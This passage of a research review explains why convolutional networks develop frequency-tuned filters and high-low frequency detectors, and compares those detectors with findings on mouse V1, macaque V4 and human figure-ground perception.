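The resulting profile peaked at intermediate frequencies and hardly varied between trained networks. On CIFAR-10, the profiles of VGG11 networks trained from different random weights had a correlation of 0.99, and those of VGG11 and ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.87. The correlation between the profiles of trained and untrained networks was close to zero.

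This profile forms even when a network has no real categories to learn. Chowers and Weiss trained VGG11 on random labels, which it could only memorise, and its profile had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.96 with the normal one, depending on the dataset. The profile therefore can't be explained by intermediate frequencies being best for recognising objects, even though high frequencies often contain noise and very low ones depend on the lighting. Chowers and Weiss also found that modern networks performed almost as well with fixed random filters in the first layer as with learned ones.

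The frozen-filter result shows that frequency tuning doesn't have to occur in the first layer, not that it is useless to a classifier. In a network with 64 first-layer filters and patches three pixels wide, each patch contains only 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 numbers, counting the three colours. Random filters can preserve most of this information, and the next layers can compute frequency-tuned responses from it. Training on random labels would be a more informative test of high-low frequency detectors. If the detectors also formed in networks that memorise random labels, their usefulness for recognising real categories would be a much weaker explanation.

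### Why gradient descent favours some frequencies

Chowers and Weiss explained the profile with a simplified network that has one layer of filters, averages their outputs over all positions, and contains no rectification. They assumed that the labels are uncorrelated with the individual frequency patterns, which they checked was nearly true of real labels, and that different patches of a picture are uncorrelated. Let s be the typical amplitude of a pattern in the training patches. After t steps of gradient descent, the sensitivity to that pattern is approximately

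e ∝ [1 − (1 − ηs²)ᵗ] / s.

As an illustration, let s = 1/f, following Field's rule, and let the step size η be 0.5:

| Training steps | Sensitivity at f = 1 | Sensitivity at f = 4 | Sensitivity at f = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 3.83 | 2.84 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 13.7 |

At the start of training, sensitivity follows the amplitude of the pictures, so it is greatest at low frequencies. The peak then moves to intermediate frequencies and eventually to high ones, where e approaches 1/s. At that point the filters cancel the pictures' uneven spectrum, which makes neighbouring outputs uncorrelated (whitening). Ordinary networks stop training well before they reach this point. Colours 10 pixels apart had a correlation above 0.5 in the pictures, but about 0.2 in trained first layers.

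The profile describes all the filters together. Mixing the filters with one another, as a rotation mixes a set of axes, doesn't change it, so a layer of Gabor filters can have the same profile as a layer of messy filters that each respond to several bands. The amplitude spectrum helps determine which frequencies a first layer passes on, but explaining why individual neurons specialise in one band and one orientation requires the uneven distribution of responses that ICA and sparse coding exploit.

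Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, studied the effect of weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. Representation cost is the smallest total of squared weights with which a network can compute a given function. In a simplified network without rectification, a convolution multiplies each frequency separately. With one channel per layer, the overall weight v for a frequency is just the product of the L weights it passes through. The cheapest way to produce v is to give all the layers equal weights, at a cost of

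L · |v|^(2/L).

This changes how a network prefers to divide its sensitivity. Suppose it can give one frequency a weight of 1 or two frequencies weights of 0.5 each. With one layer, two frequencies are cheaper, at a cost of 0.5 instead of 1. With two layers, both options cost 2. With four layers, two frequencies cost 5.7 and one costs 4. Deeper networks should therefore concentrate on fewer frequencies, and the ones worth keeping are those that are strong in the training data. For one layer, the penalty multiplies each weight by

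s² / (α + s²),

where α is the strength of the weight decay. If α = 0.1, a frequency with amplitude 1 keeps 91% of its weight and one with amplitude 0.1 keeps 9%.

Godfrey and colleagues predicted that networks would be most sensitive to the frequencies common in their training images, and that greater depth and stronger weight decay would increase this effect. They tested this partly by removing the low frequencies from CIFAR-10 and a small subset of ImageNet before training. Networks trained on the filtered images had a different sensitivity profile from those trained on the originals, and stronger weight decay made sensitivity follow the training data more closely. Depth had the predicted effect in convolutional networks similar to those the theory describes, but its effect was less clear in VGG networks trained on unfiltered images.

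The theory also failed to predict that networks trained without low frequencies would remain sensitive to the very lowest ones. Its predictions could fail in networks with residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, and in a network that learned by comparing pictures instead of from labels. ResNetV2-50 has residual connections and still contains high-low frequency detectors, so the theory can't fully explain how these form. The paper gives the power of natural images an exponent close to 1, which is the value in Field's rule for amplitude, but its argument requires only that power falls as frequency rises.

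The two theories seem to disagree, since one predicts that sensitivity follows the amplitude of the training data and the other that it eventually opposes it. They are compatible if one keeps track of what the penalty multiplies. When labels have only chance correlations with each frequency, the unpenalised weight is proportional to 1/s. Applying the penalty gives

v ∝ s / (α + s²),

which peaks where s² = α. With s = 1/f and α = 0.1, the values at f = 1, 4 and 16 are 0.91, 1.54 and 0.60. Weight decay and a limited number of training steps thus both produce a peak at intermediate frequencies, which matches the sensitivity that Krishnamachari's group measured in ImageNet classifiers.

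### Low frequencies first

Networks also tend to learn the low-frequency parts of a function before the high-frequency parts. Rahaman and colleagues found this tendency, known as spectral bias, in networks with rectification in 2019. "Frequency" here means how rapidly a network's output changes as its input changes, not how fine the pattern in a picture is. A classifier that responds to very fine stripes could still be a low-frequency function if its output changed slowly as the stripes became stronger.

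A similar order can apply to spatial frequency, for a different reason. In a linear model that starts from zero, the weight for a frequency with amplitude s grows as

v(t) = (1 − e^(−s²t)) · v_final,

so it reaches half its final value after a time of (ln 2)/s². If s = 1/f, doubling the spatial frequency makes this take four times as long. One would therefore expect a network to learn coarse patterns before fine ones. This could affect when the two inputs to a high-low frequency detector mature, but doesn't explain why a later neuron subtracts one from the other. One could look for the order directly by saving copies of InceptionV1 during training and factorising the detectors' weights in each copy.

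Deza and Konkle (2020), in *Emergent Properties of Foveated Perceptual Systems*, tracked frequency sensitivity during training and varied the training pictures. They were studying foveated vision, which, like human sight, is sharper at the centre than at the edges. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-18 to recognise 20 kinds of scene under four conditions: nearly unaltered pictures, texture distorted towards the edges, blur increasing towards the edges, and the same blur everywhere. They trained ten networks of each type under each condition, 80 in total.

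The uniform blur had a standard deviation of about 3.5 pixels in pictures 256 pixels wide. It preserves about 79% of the contrast of a grating with 32-pixel cycles, but only 2% of the contrast of one with 8-pixel cycles. AlexNets trained on these pictures learned mostly low-frequency Gabor filters, and ResNets learned low-frequency filters with a centre and a surround. When the blur increased towards the edges of the picture, the first layer contained both high- and low-frequency filters. These networks still classified low-frequency pictures better than high-frequency ones, which suggests that the later layers made less use of the high-frequency filters.

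Deza and Konkle tested the networks at six points, from before training to epoch 120 for AlexNet and epoch 80 for ResNet-18, where an epoch is one pass through the training pictures. They report that their main findings held throughout learning. The experiment is good evidence that frequency tuning depends on the training data. But they didn't look for high-low frequency detectors, so it can't replace the missing test of frequency borders. Uniform blur also removes fine texture altogether, so if the detectors did disappear, it could be because they lost their high-frequency inputs.

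### Why later filters become smooth

Training also changes the spatial layout of weights in later layers. In *How Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Lose Spatial Information with Training*, Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022) split the three-by-three patches of weights in VGG11 into nine standard patterns, ordered from smooth to rapidly varying. On CIFAR-10, the patches in layers 2 to 6 became smoother with training, while those in layers 1, 7 and 8 did not. On ImageNet, they became smoother in every layer except the first.

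Tomasini and colleagues interpret smooth weights as spatial pooling, which adds up responses over an area, making a network less sensitive to small deformations of the picture. They also found that networks become more sensitive to random noise, because rectified noise accumulates during pooling instead of cancelling out. The same accumulation lets a neuron measure fine texture. As the earlier example with the weights 1, 2, 1 showed, smooth patches of weights don't make a neuron prefer smooth parts of the picture.

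The weights of high-low frequency detectors fit the trend towards smoothness. If the Sobel filter's 1-2-1 pattern is split into the same nine patterns, 89% of its squared weight goes to a plain difference between left and right, one of the two smoothest patterns after uniform weights, and the rest goes to a more rapidly varying pattern. Therefore, once the network has neurons for fine and coarse texture, subtracting one side from the other is among the simplest layouts it could learn. But edge detectors also use this layout, so smoothness doesn't explain why high-low frequency detectors apply it to frequency.

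The study also suggests a possible use for rotated copies. A later neuron can combine transformed copies of a filter, such as rotated ones, to become less sensitive to the transformation, which Tomasini and colleagues call channel pooling. To see how much it contributes, they randomly rearranged the connections between neurons in successive layers while keeping each patch of weights intact. This removed only part of the networks' stability under small deformations, so the networks used both kinds of pooling. The experiment covered deformations in general and didn't isolate rotation, but it suggests that training can favour transformed copies because later layers combine them, as mixed3b 345 does with frequency detectors of opposite polarity.

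### Fourier features from invariance

Another explanation starts from symmetry rather than the contents of photographs. *Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) proved that, under certain conditions, a network whose output is invariant to a group of transformations must have the waves of a Fourier transform as its weights. A group is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a ring of pixels by a whole number of pixels.

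The ring shows why this happens. Let one neuron have a complex weight W(j) for each pixel j, and let its output be

φ(x) = | Σ W(j) · x(j) |².

Suppose this output stays the same for every picture x when the ring turns by one step. Then turning the weights by one step can't change the output either, which is possible only if it multiplies all the weights by the same number c of size 1:

W(j + 1) = c · W(j).

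After d steps the ring is back where it started, so cᵈ = 1. The only solutions are c = exp(2πik/d) for a whole number k, and therefore

W(j) = u · exp(2πikj/d),

where u is a constant. This is a wave with k cycles around the ring. In real numbers, it corresponds to two filters a quarter of a cycle apart whose squared outputs are added together, much like the textbook model of a complex cell.

The general theorem covers any finite group, including those in which the order of two transformations matters. It requires that the output be invariant to every transformation in the group and that each neuron's weights can produce the full range of possible outputs, which for the ring means that they aren't all zero. It also requires a property called "unitary symmetries". For the ring, this means that if two sets of weights compute the same function and have the same size for each neuron, each neuron's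 weights can differ only by a complex factor of size 1. If the weights of different neurons are also orthogonal and there are enough neurons, together the weights make up the complete Fourier transform.

For a deep network, Marchetti and colleagues showed that the first layer can meet these requirements under further conditions. An ordinary classifier falls short of most of them:

| Condition | Ordinary convolutional classifier |
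|---|---|
| The output is exactly invariant to a finite group | Roughly true for small shifts, but not for large rotations |
| The first layer has complex weights | The weights are real |
| Weights of different first-layer neurons are orthogonal | Training doesn't enforce this |
| The first activation function is smooth, with a suitable curvature at zero | ReLU has a corner at zero |
| Near zero, later layers give each first-layer output a different, non-zero weight | Averaging over positions gives shifted copies equal weights |

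Marchetti and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch with real weights. They also acknowledge that Gabor filters fade out at their edges, while the theorem's waves cover the whole input. They proved another result for approximately invariant networks, but it guarantees only that the group's structure can be recovered from the weights. In their experiments, small networks trained explicitly for invariance and orthogonality usually recovered this structure, even with considerable noise in the data.

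The condition on later layers matters most for convolutional networks. If a network applies one filter at every position and averages the rectified outputs, shifting the picture doesn't change the result, apart from effects at the edges. This is true of any filter, so invariance to shifts doesn't force the filter to become a wave. The Gabor filters in such a network need another explanation, and the statistics of natural images provide one that doesn't depend on these conditions.

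The same reasoning applies to rotation. A layer trained for invariance to rotation can learn circular harmonics, which are patterns that vary as waves around a centre, and Marchetti and colleagues show a network that did. But a network can also learn rotated copies of a filter of any shape and add up their responses with equal weight. InceptionV1's frequency detectors are closer to this second solution, though the network as a whole is not invariant to rotation. The theorem also covers only weights that apply directly to the input, not the later layers where the detectors form.

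## Do animal brains contain similar neurons?

Animals also need to find where one object ends and another begins. If networks learn high-low frequency detectors because a change in frequency often marks such a boundary, similar neurons could be useful in a brain. The visual cortex already has the inputs they would need, since different neurons there respond most strongly to different spatial frequencies. Finding out whether any neurons compare the frequencies on two sides of a border is harder, because researchers can't read a brain's weights as Schubert's group read those of InceptionV1.

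### Frequency tuning in mice

A pattern looks finer from farther away, so physiologists measure spatial frequency in cycles per degree of visual angle. A fist at arm's length covers about ten degrees. In *Diversity of spatiotemporal coding reveals specialized visual processing streams*, Han, Vermaercke and Bonin (2022) showed mice random patterns centred on frequencies from 0.02 to 0.32 cycles per degree and recorded more than 30,000 neurons in eight areas of the cortex. Neurons in V1 responded most strongly to low frequencies, while several areas towards the back of the visual cortex preferred higher ones. Preferences also varied widely within each area.

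The closest match to high-low frequency detectors comes from Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They fitted Gabor patterns to 1,000 neurons in mouse V1 and found a median preferred frequency of 0.064 cycles per degree, or one cycle every 15.55 degrees. The middle 90% of neurons ranged from 0.017 to 0.17 cycles per degree.

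These patterns are coarse by primate standards. Luongo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Mice and primates use distinct strategies for visual segmentation*, give a peak acuity of 5 cycles per degree for the centre of a macaque's gaze and 0.05 for a mouse. A pattern that counts as high-frequency for a mouse neuron can have cycles as wide as a fist at arm's length.

### Varied images that excite the same neuron

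Ding and colleagues recorded neurons in the upper layers of V1 in awake mice, using a fluorescent protein that brightens when a neuron is active. The mice saw 5,100 greyscale photographs from ImageNet for half a second each. Overnight, the group trained small convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response to any image, and used them to synthesise new images. The next day, they showed the mice these images and recorded the same neurons again.

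A neuron's response to the same photograph varies from one showing to the next, so even a perfect model couldn't predict every response. The group therefore divided the correlation between predicted and recorded responses by the highest correlation that the noise allowed:

CC_norm = CC_abs / CC_max.

For example, if noise limits the correlation to 0.8 and the model achieves 0.57, the normalised value is 0.71. The median normalised value across 33,714 neurons in 14 mice was also 0.71.

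For each neuron, the group first synthesised the single most exciting image, much as in feature visualization. Starting from 20 noisy copies of it, a program then minimised

L = (1/20) Σ max(0.85 − rᵢ/r*, 0) − λ · min d(Iᵢ, Iⱼ),

where rᵢ is the predicted response to image Iᵢ, r* is the response to the most exciting image, and d is the distance between two images, pixel by pixel. The first term disappears once every image produces at least 85% of the best response. The second pushes apart the two images that are most alike, and λ sets how hard it pushes. The result is a set of "varied exciting inputs", which reveal what can change in an image without losing the neuron's response.

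Pixel distance has an advantage over the diversity term that Schubert's group used, which is barely sensitive to changes in layout. If a mouse neuron also responded to the mirror image of its preferred pattern, this search would have favored that image. The search started near the best image, so it might have missed very different arrangements, but searches that started from plain noise gave similar results.

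In the living mice, the varied images produced 75% of the response to the most exciting image, compared with the 85% that the model predicted. Images that differed less from the most exciting one, but in random directions, produced only 55% of the response to the varied images. The neurons therefore tolerated some changes better than other, smaller ones. Activity in the mouse's cortex also distinguished the varied images from one another. Given the recorded population's activity, a simple classifier was 80% accurate at identifying which of two varied images had appeared, compared with 50% for guessing.

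These images are far from everyday input. Only 0.006% of 41 million photo patches produced at least 85% of a neuron's best response in the model. The experiment therefore describes each neuron's strongest responses, as feature visualization does for neurons in a classifier.

### A receptive field in two parts

For some neurons, the varied images were nearly identical, as they would be for a simple cell. A few neurons kept responding when a striped pattern shifted, as a complex cell does. Many combined these behaviors, which Ding and colleagues call "bipartite". One part of the receptive field responded to different crops of the same texture, so shifting the texture did not reduce the response much. The other part required a fixed pattern in a fixed position.

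To test this description, the group built images from it:

image = m_V · T + m_F · I*,

where T is a random crop of a texture synthesised for the neuron, I* is the neuron's most exciting image, and the masks m_V and m_F select the variable and fixed parts. For comparison, the group also synthesised a texture that filled the whole receptive field. In the mice, the two-part images drove neurons at 86% of the level of the original varied images, compared with 31% for the whole-field textures. A neuron that tolerated shifts everywhere would have responded well to both.

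The group mostly tested neurons whose preferred images varied a lot, but it reports that the findings also held for randomly chosen neurons. Electrode recordings gave similar results, so the two parts are unlikely to be an artefact of the imaging, such as mixed signals from neighbouring neurons.

Tolerance varied continuously across the population. One index measures how well a neuron keeps responding as the texture covers more of its receptive field. Its median was 0.53 for simulated simple cells, 0.87 for simulated complex cells and 0.65 for mouse neurons. "Bipartite" therefore describes a widespread tendency rather than a small, distinct group of neurons.

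Both parts contributed to the response. Blanking out the fixed part of the most exciting image reduced the response in the mice to 74%, and blanking out the variable part reduced it to 33%. The masks left some of the unwanted content visible, so blanking out each part completely might have reduced the response further.

### Does the division follow spatial frequency?

The evidence about frequency comes from 1,200 neurons in six mice, but Ding and colleagues ran these tests on the model, not the animals. The two parts were too small for their frequencies to be measured directly, so the group filled the fixed part with more of the variable part's texture and checked whether the median frequency of the whole image rose. It rose for about 77% of neurons and fell for about 5%, so the variable part usually preferred the finer pattern. Simulated simple and complex cells showed only very slight differences,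 in opposite directions, which suggests that the method doesn't create the bias.

Natural images gave a weaker result. The group kept one part of a neuron's most exciting image, filled the other part with 10,000 crops of photographs, and correlated the frequency of each crop with the predicted response. The median correlation was −0.14 for the fixed part and 0.09 for the variable part. Both have the expected sign, but frequency accounted for only about 2% and 1% of the variation in a typical neuron's response (the squares of the correlations). Most of the variation must depend on other properties of the crops, such as their orientation or exact pattern.

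In the most direct test, the group took photographs of birds with hand-drawn outlines and replaced the bird and the background with gratings. Some pictures contained one uniform grating, and the rest contained two that differed in frequency, orientation or both. The group then used the model to select the crop that most excited each neuron.

| Difference between bird and background | Share of test pictures | Neurons that preferred it |
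|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0.9% |
| Frequency alone | 25% | 39.2% |
| Orientation alone | 25% | 21.6% |
| Both | 25% | 38.3% |

Almost every neuron preferred a boundary, whereas 83.3% of simulated simple cells and 75% of simulated complex cells preferred a uniform grating. Frequency mattered more than orientation. The preferred pictures with a boundary contained a difference in frequency 78% of the time and a difference in orientation 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the pictures with a boundary would give 67% for each, so the figure for frequency was only 11 percentage points above chance.

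The coarsest gratings also complicate the result. Their cycles were up to 58 degrees wide, while the group's simulated receptive fields were at most about 44 degrees across, counting two standard deviations on each side of the centre. Within such a field, a very coarse grating looks like a patch of light, dark or gradual shading, so some borders in the test may have differed in brightness as well as frequency. Brightness alone can't explain the result, because the simulated simple cells, which respond to brightness edges, usually responded most strongly to uniform gratings.

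### How close is the match?

Ding and colleagues write that the two parts "closely" parallel the high-low frequency detectors of artificial networks, and suggest that brains and networks may share this way of detecting boundaries. The strongest similarity is that, in both cases, many of the preferred images have finer detail on one side of the receptive field than on the other.

The main difference is that the mouse neurons respond best when one part of the image contains a fixed pattern. In InceptionV1, the HF-factor and the LF-factor both measure texture, so a detector should respond to many coarse patterns on its low-frequency side, wherever their light and dark areas fall. The mouse neurons were more selective, and their response fell to 55% when random patches of photographs replaced the fixed pattern.

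That result alone doesn't rule out a high-low frequency detector, because random patches often contain fine detail, which would inhibit the detector's coarse side. The 86% for two-part images doesn't rule one out either, because a detector that responded to any coarse texture would also respond to one that never changed.

For a better test, the group let both parts of the model vary. They synthesised a second texture for the part that had been fixed and used random crops of it, which roughly matches the InceptionV1 circuit. The resulting images were less like the neurons' original varied images and excited the neurons less. This suggests that many mouse neurons require a particular pattern on one side, so a texture comparison like the one in InceptionV1 can't fully describe them.

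The neurons' response also depended on the texture on the variable side. When the group substituted textures it had synthesised for other neurons, the response fell to 74%. High-low frequency detector 136 in mixed3a, by contrast, responds to textures as varied as feathers, latticework and brushed metal. But the fall is moderate, and some of the substituted textures may have had the wrong frequency.

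The proportion of neurons differs too. About 77% of the mouse neurons had a finer variable part, but Schubert's group counted only fifteen detectors among the 256 neurons of mixed3a, or 6%. But the criteria differ, and a neuron can more easily show a slight bias towards finer texture on one side than a clear response to frequency change. One could compare them fairly by showing the mice the rotating two-sided patterns and calculating the score D for each neuron. If the neurons resemble high-low frequency detectors, many should stop firing when the fine and coarse sides swap places, even with a new coarse pattern.

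Studying the wiring could settle the comparison more directly. Ding and colleagues also used MICrONS, a dataset that combines recordings from a mouse's visual cortex with a map of its connections from electron microscopy. They examined 19 neurons that formed 706 connections with other neurons in the upper layers of V1. They scored how varied each neuron's preferred images were, on a scale from 0 for an ideal simple cell to 1 for an ideal complex cell. The receiving neurons scored 0.16 higher on average than the neurons that connected to them. For neighbours that came close enough to connect but didn't, the difference was 0.14.

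Tolerance thus increases slightly from one neuron to the next, as it does from simple to complex cells in Hubel and Wiesel's theory. But the analysis doesn't show whether a bipartite neuron adds fine-texture inputs on one side and subtracts them on the other, which is how a high-low frequency detector works. Finding out would require mapping many inputs to the same neuron and measuring the frequency preference of each.

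### Can mice use texture to separate objects?

Neurons that respond at object boundaries don't necessarily enable an animal to recognise an object against every background. Luongo and colleagues tested this ability by training mice to touch the side of a screen that contained a square. The square and its background moved in opposite directions. In one condition their stripes were at right angles, in another their stripes were parallel but offset, and in a third both had irregular, natural-looking textures.

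The mice learned the first task to 88% accuracy in 7 days and the second to 77% in 9 days. With natural textures, they reached only about 71% after 13 days. Two macaques exceeded 90% in all three conditions within the first session.

Three of four mice eventually mastered the natural textures over 26 sessions of gradual training, but averaged only 60% on new ones. On the textures they had trained with, they did just as well when the motion stopped and nothing marked out the square, so they had apparently memorised which texture went with which side. Monkeys' performance on the natural textures dropped sharply without the motion, so they had been using it to see the square.

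Poor eyesight doesn't seem to explain the difference. Treeshrews failed in the same way as mice, while mouse lemurs, which are small primates, succeeded. Yet treeshrews and mouse lemurs have the same acuity of 0.5 cycles per degree.

The group also looked for a neural signal that would mark the square regardless of its texture. It recorded 736 neurons in V1 and two other areas of the mouse cortex while the square appeared at 128 positions, and mapped how each neuron's response varied with the square's position. The maps for different textures were almost unrelated, with average correlations between 0.015 and 0.034. No neuron consistently distinguished the square from the background across all six patterns.

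These results limit what bipartite neurons can do for a mouse, but they don't contradict the findings of Ding and colleagues. In all three conditions, the square and the background had similar spatial frequencies, so a perfect high-low frequency detector would have had little to respond to. A neuron can also be sensitive to one kind of texture border without signalling objects in general. The mice did well when the stripes differed in orientation, so they can use some texture borders.

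The missing experiment would show mice a square with a finer or coarser texture than its background, with the two matched for brightness and contrast. If mice trained to find the square in some textures also found it in new ones, they could use frequency change as a cue. Silencing the bipartite neurons during the task would then test whether the mice need them to use that cue.

### Blur tuning in monkeys

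Evidence from primates comes from V4, an area further along the visual pathway that helps process shape. Oleskiw, Nowack and Pasupathy (2018), in *Joint coding of shape and blur in area V4*, recorded 65 neurons in two macaques while showing the animals simple shapes at up to nine levels of blur. About 65% of the neurons responded less as the blur increased, and another 17% responded most strongly at an intermediate level.

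Blurring a shape also makes it look larger and fainter and rounds its corners, so the group tested these explanations separately. Changing the size of the shapes by 10% in either direction didn't significantly alter the effect of blur in any of the 26 neurons tested. In 31 of 34 neurons, reducing the contrast of sharp shapes had a significantly different effect from blurring them. A model of how V4 neurons respond to curved outlines couldn't explain the results either. Predictions improved significantly for 53 of the 65 neurons when the group multiplied the response to shape by a second factor for blur:

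R = S(shape) · B(blur).

Oleskiw and colleagues suggest that high frequencies suppress the neurons that prefer intermediate blur. Tuning to a middle band of frequencies can't explain this preference on its own. Blurring only removes energy from an image, so it couldn't increase the response of a neuron that simply added up the energy in its preferred band. One possible circuit subtracts the high-frequency signal from the intermediate-frequency signal. A high-low frequency detector does something similar on its coarse side, where fine texture inhibits it.

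Each shape in this experiment had the same blur all around its outline, so the experiment did not test whether neurons prefer sharp detail on one side and blur on the other, as high-low frequency detectors do. A neuron that prefers blur everywhere could produce the same results as one that prefers blur on one side only. Entezari and Bair's blur test in AlexNet had the same weakness. Their search through photographic patches would work better. Researchers could record V4 neurons' responses to many such patches and check whether any neuron prefers those with sharp detail on one side and blur on the other.

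### Which side do people see in front?

People use differences in frequency to decide which part of a picture is an object and which is the background. In 1986, Victor Klymenko and Naomi Weisstein tested this by filling the two regions of ambiguous pictures, such as the drawing that looks like either a vase or two faces, with gratings from 0.5 to 8 cycles per degree. *The Interaction of Sensory & Perceptual Variables* (Weisstein, 1988) reports that viewers mostly saw the higher-frequency region as the figure, and did so more of the time as the difference between the frequencies grew.

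Whether a region looked like the figure or the background depended on whether it was finer than the region next to it, not on how fine it was. A grating of 2 cycles per degree would tend to look like the figure next to one of 0.5, but like the background next to one of 8. A high-low frequency detector also compares two regions, but its inputs prefer particular frequencies, so it wouldn't necessarily respond equally to every pair with the same ratio.

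Klymenko, Weisstein and colleagues (1989), in *Spatial and temporal frequency in figure-ground organization*, repeated the test on a circle divided into eight sectors, after each viewer had adjusted the gratings to look equal in contrast. Whether or not the pattern flickered, the coarser region still looked like the background more than half the time, though the effect was not overwhelming. Regions that flickered faster also tended to look like background, and when the finer region flickered faster than the coarser one, neither cue consistently determined which one looked like background.

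The finer region also appears closer. Weisstein describes an experiment with James Brown in which viewers saw the higher-frequency parts of a display in front of the lower-frequency parts. The researchers measured the effect by adding slight differences between the two eyes' views until the parts appeared at the same depth. Perspective alone would make the finer region look farther away, since distance makes a texture look finer. Focus may explain the effect, because people usually focus on the object they are looking at.

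These judgments show that the direction of a frequency change can carry information that a boundary alone does not, though they don't identify the neurons responsible. A neuron such as mixed3b 345, which responds similarly whichever side is finer, could help locate the border between two gratings but couldn't determine which one looks like the figure. For that, a visual system would need some record of which side is finer, such as the responses of polarity-preserving neurons like the high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a.
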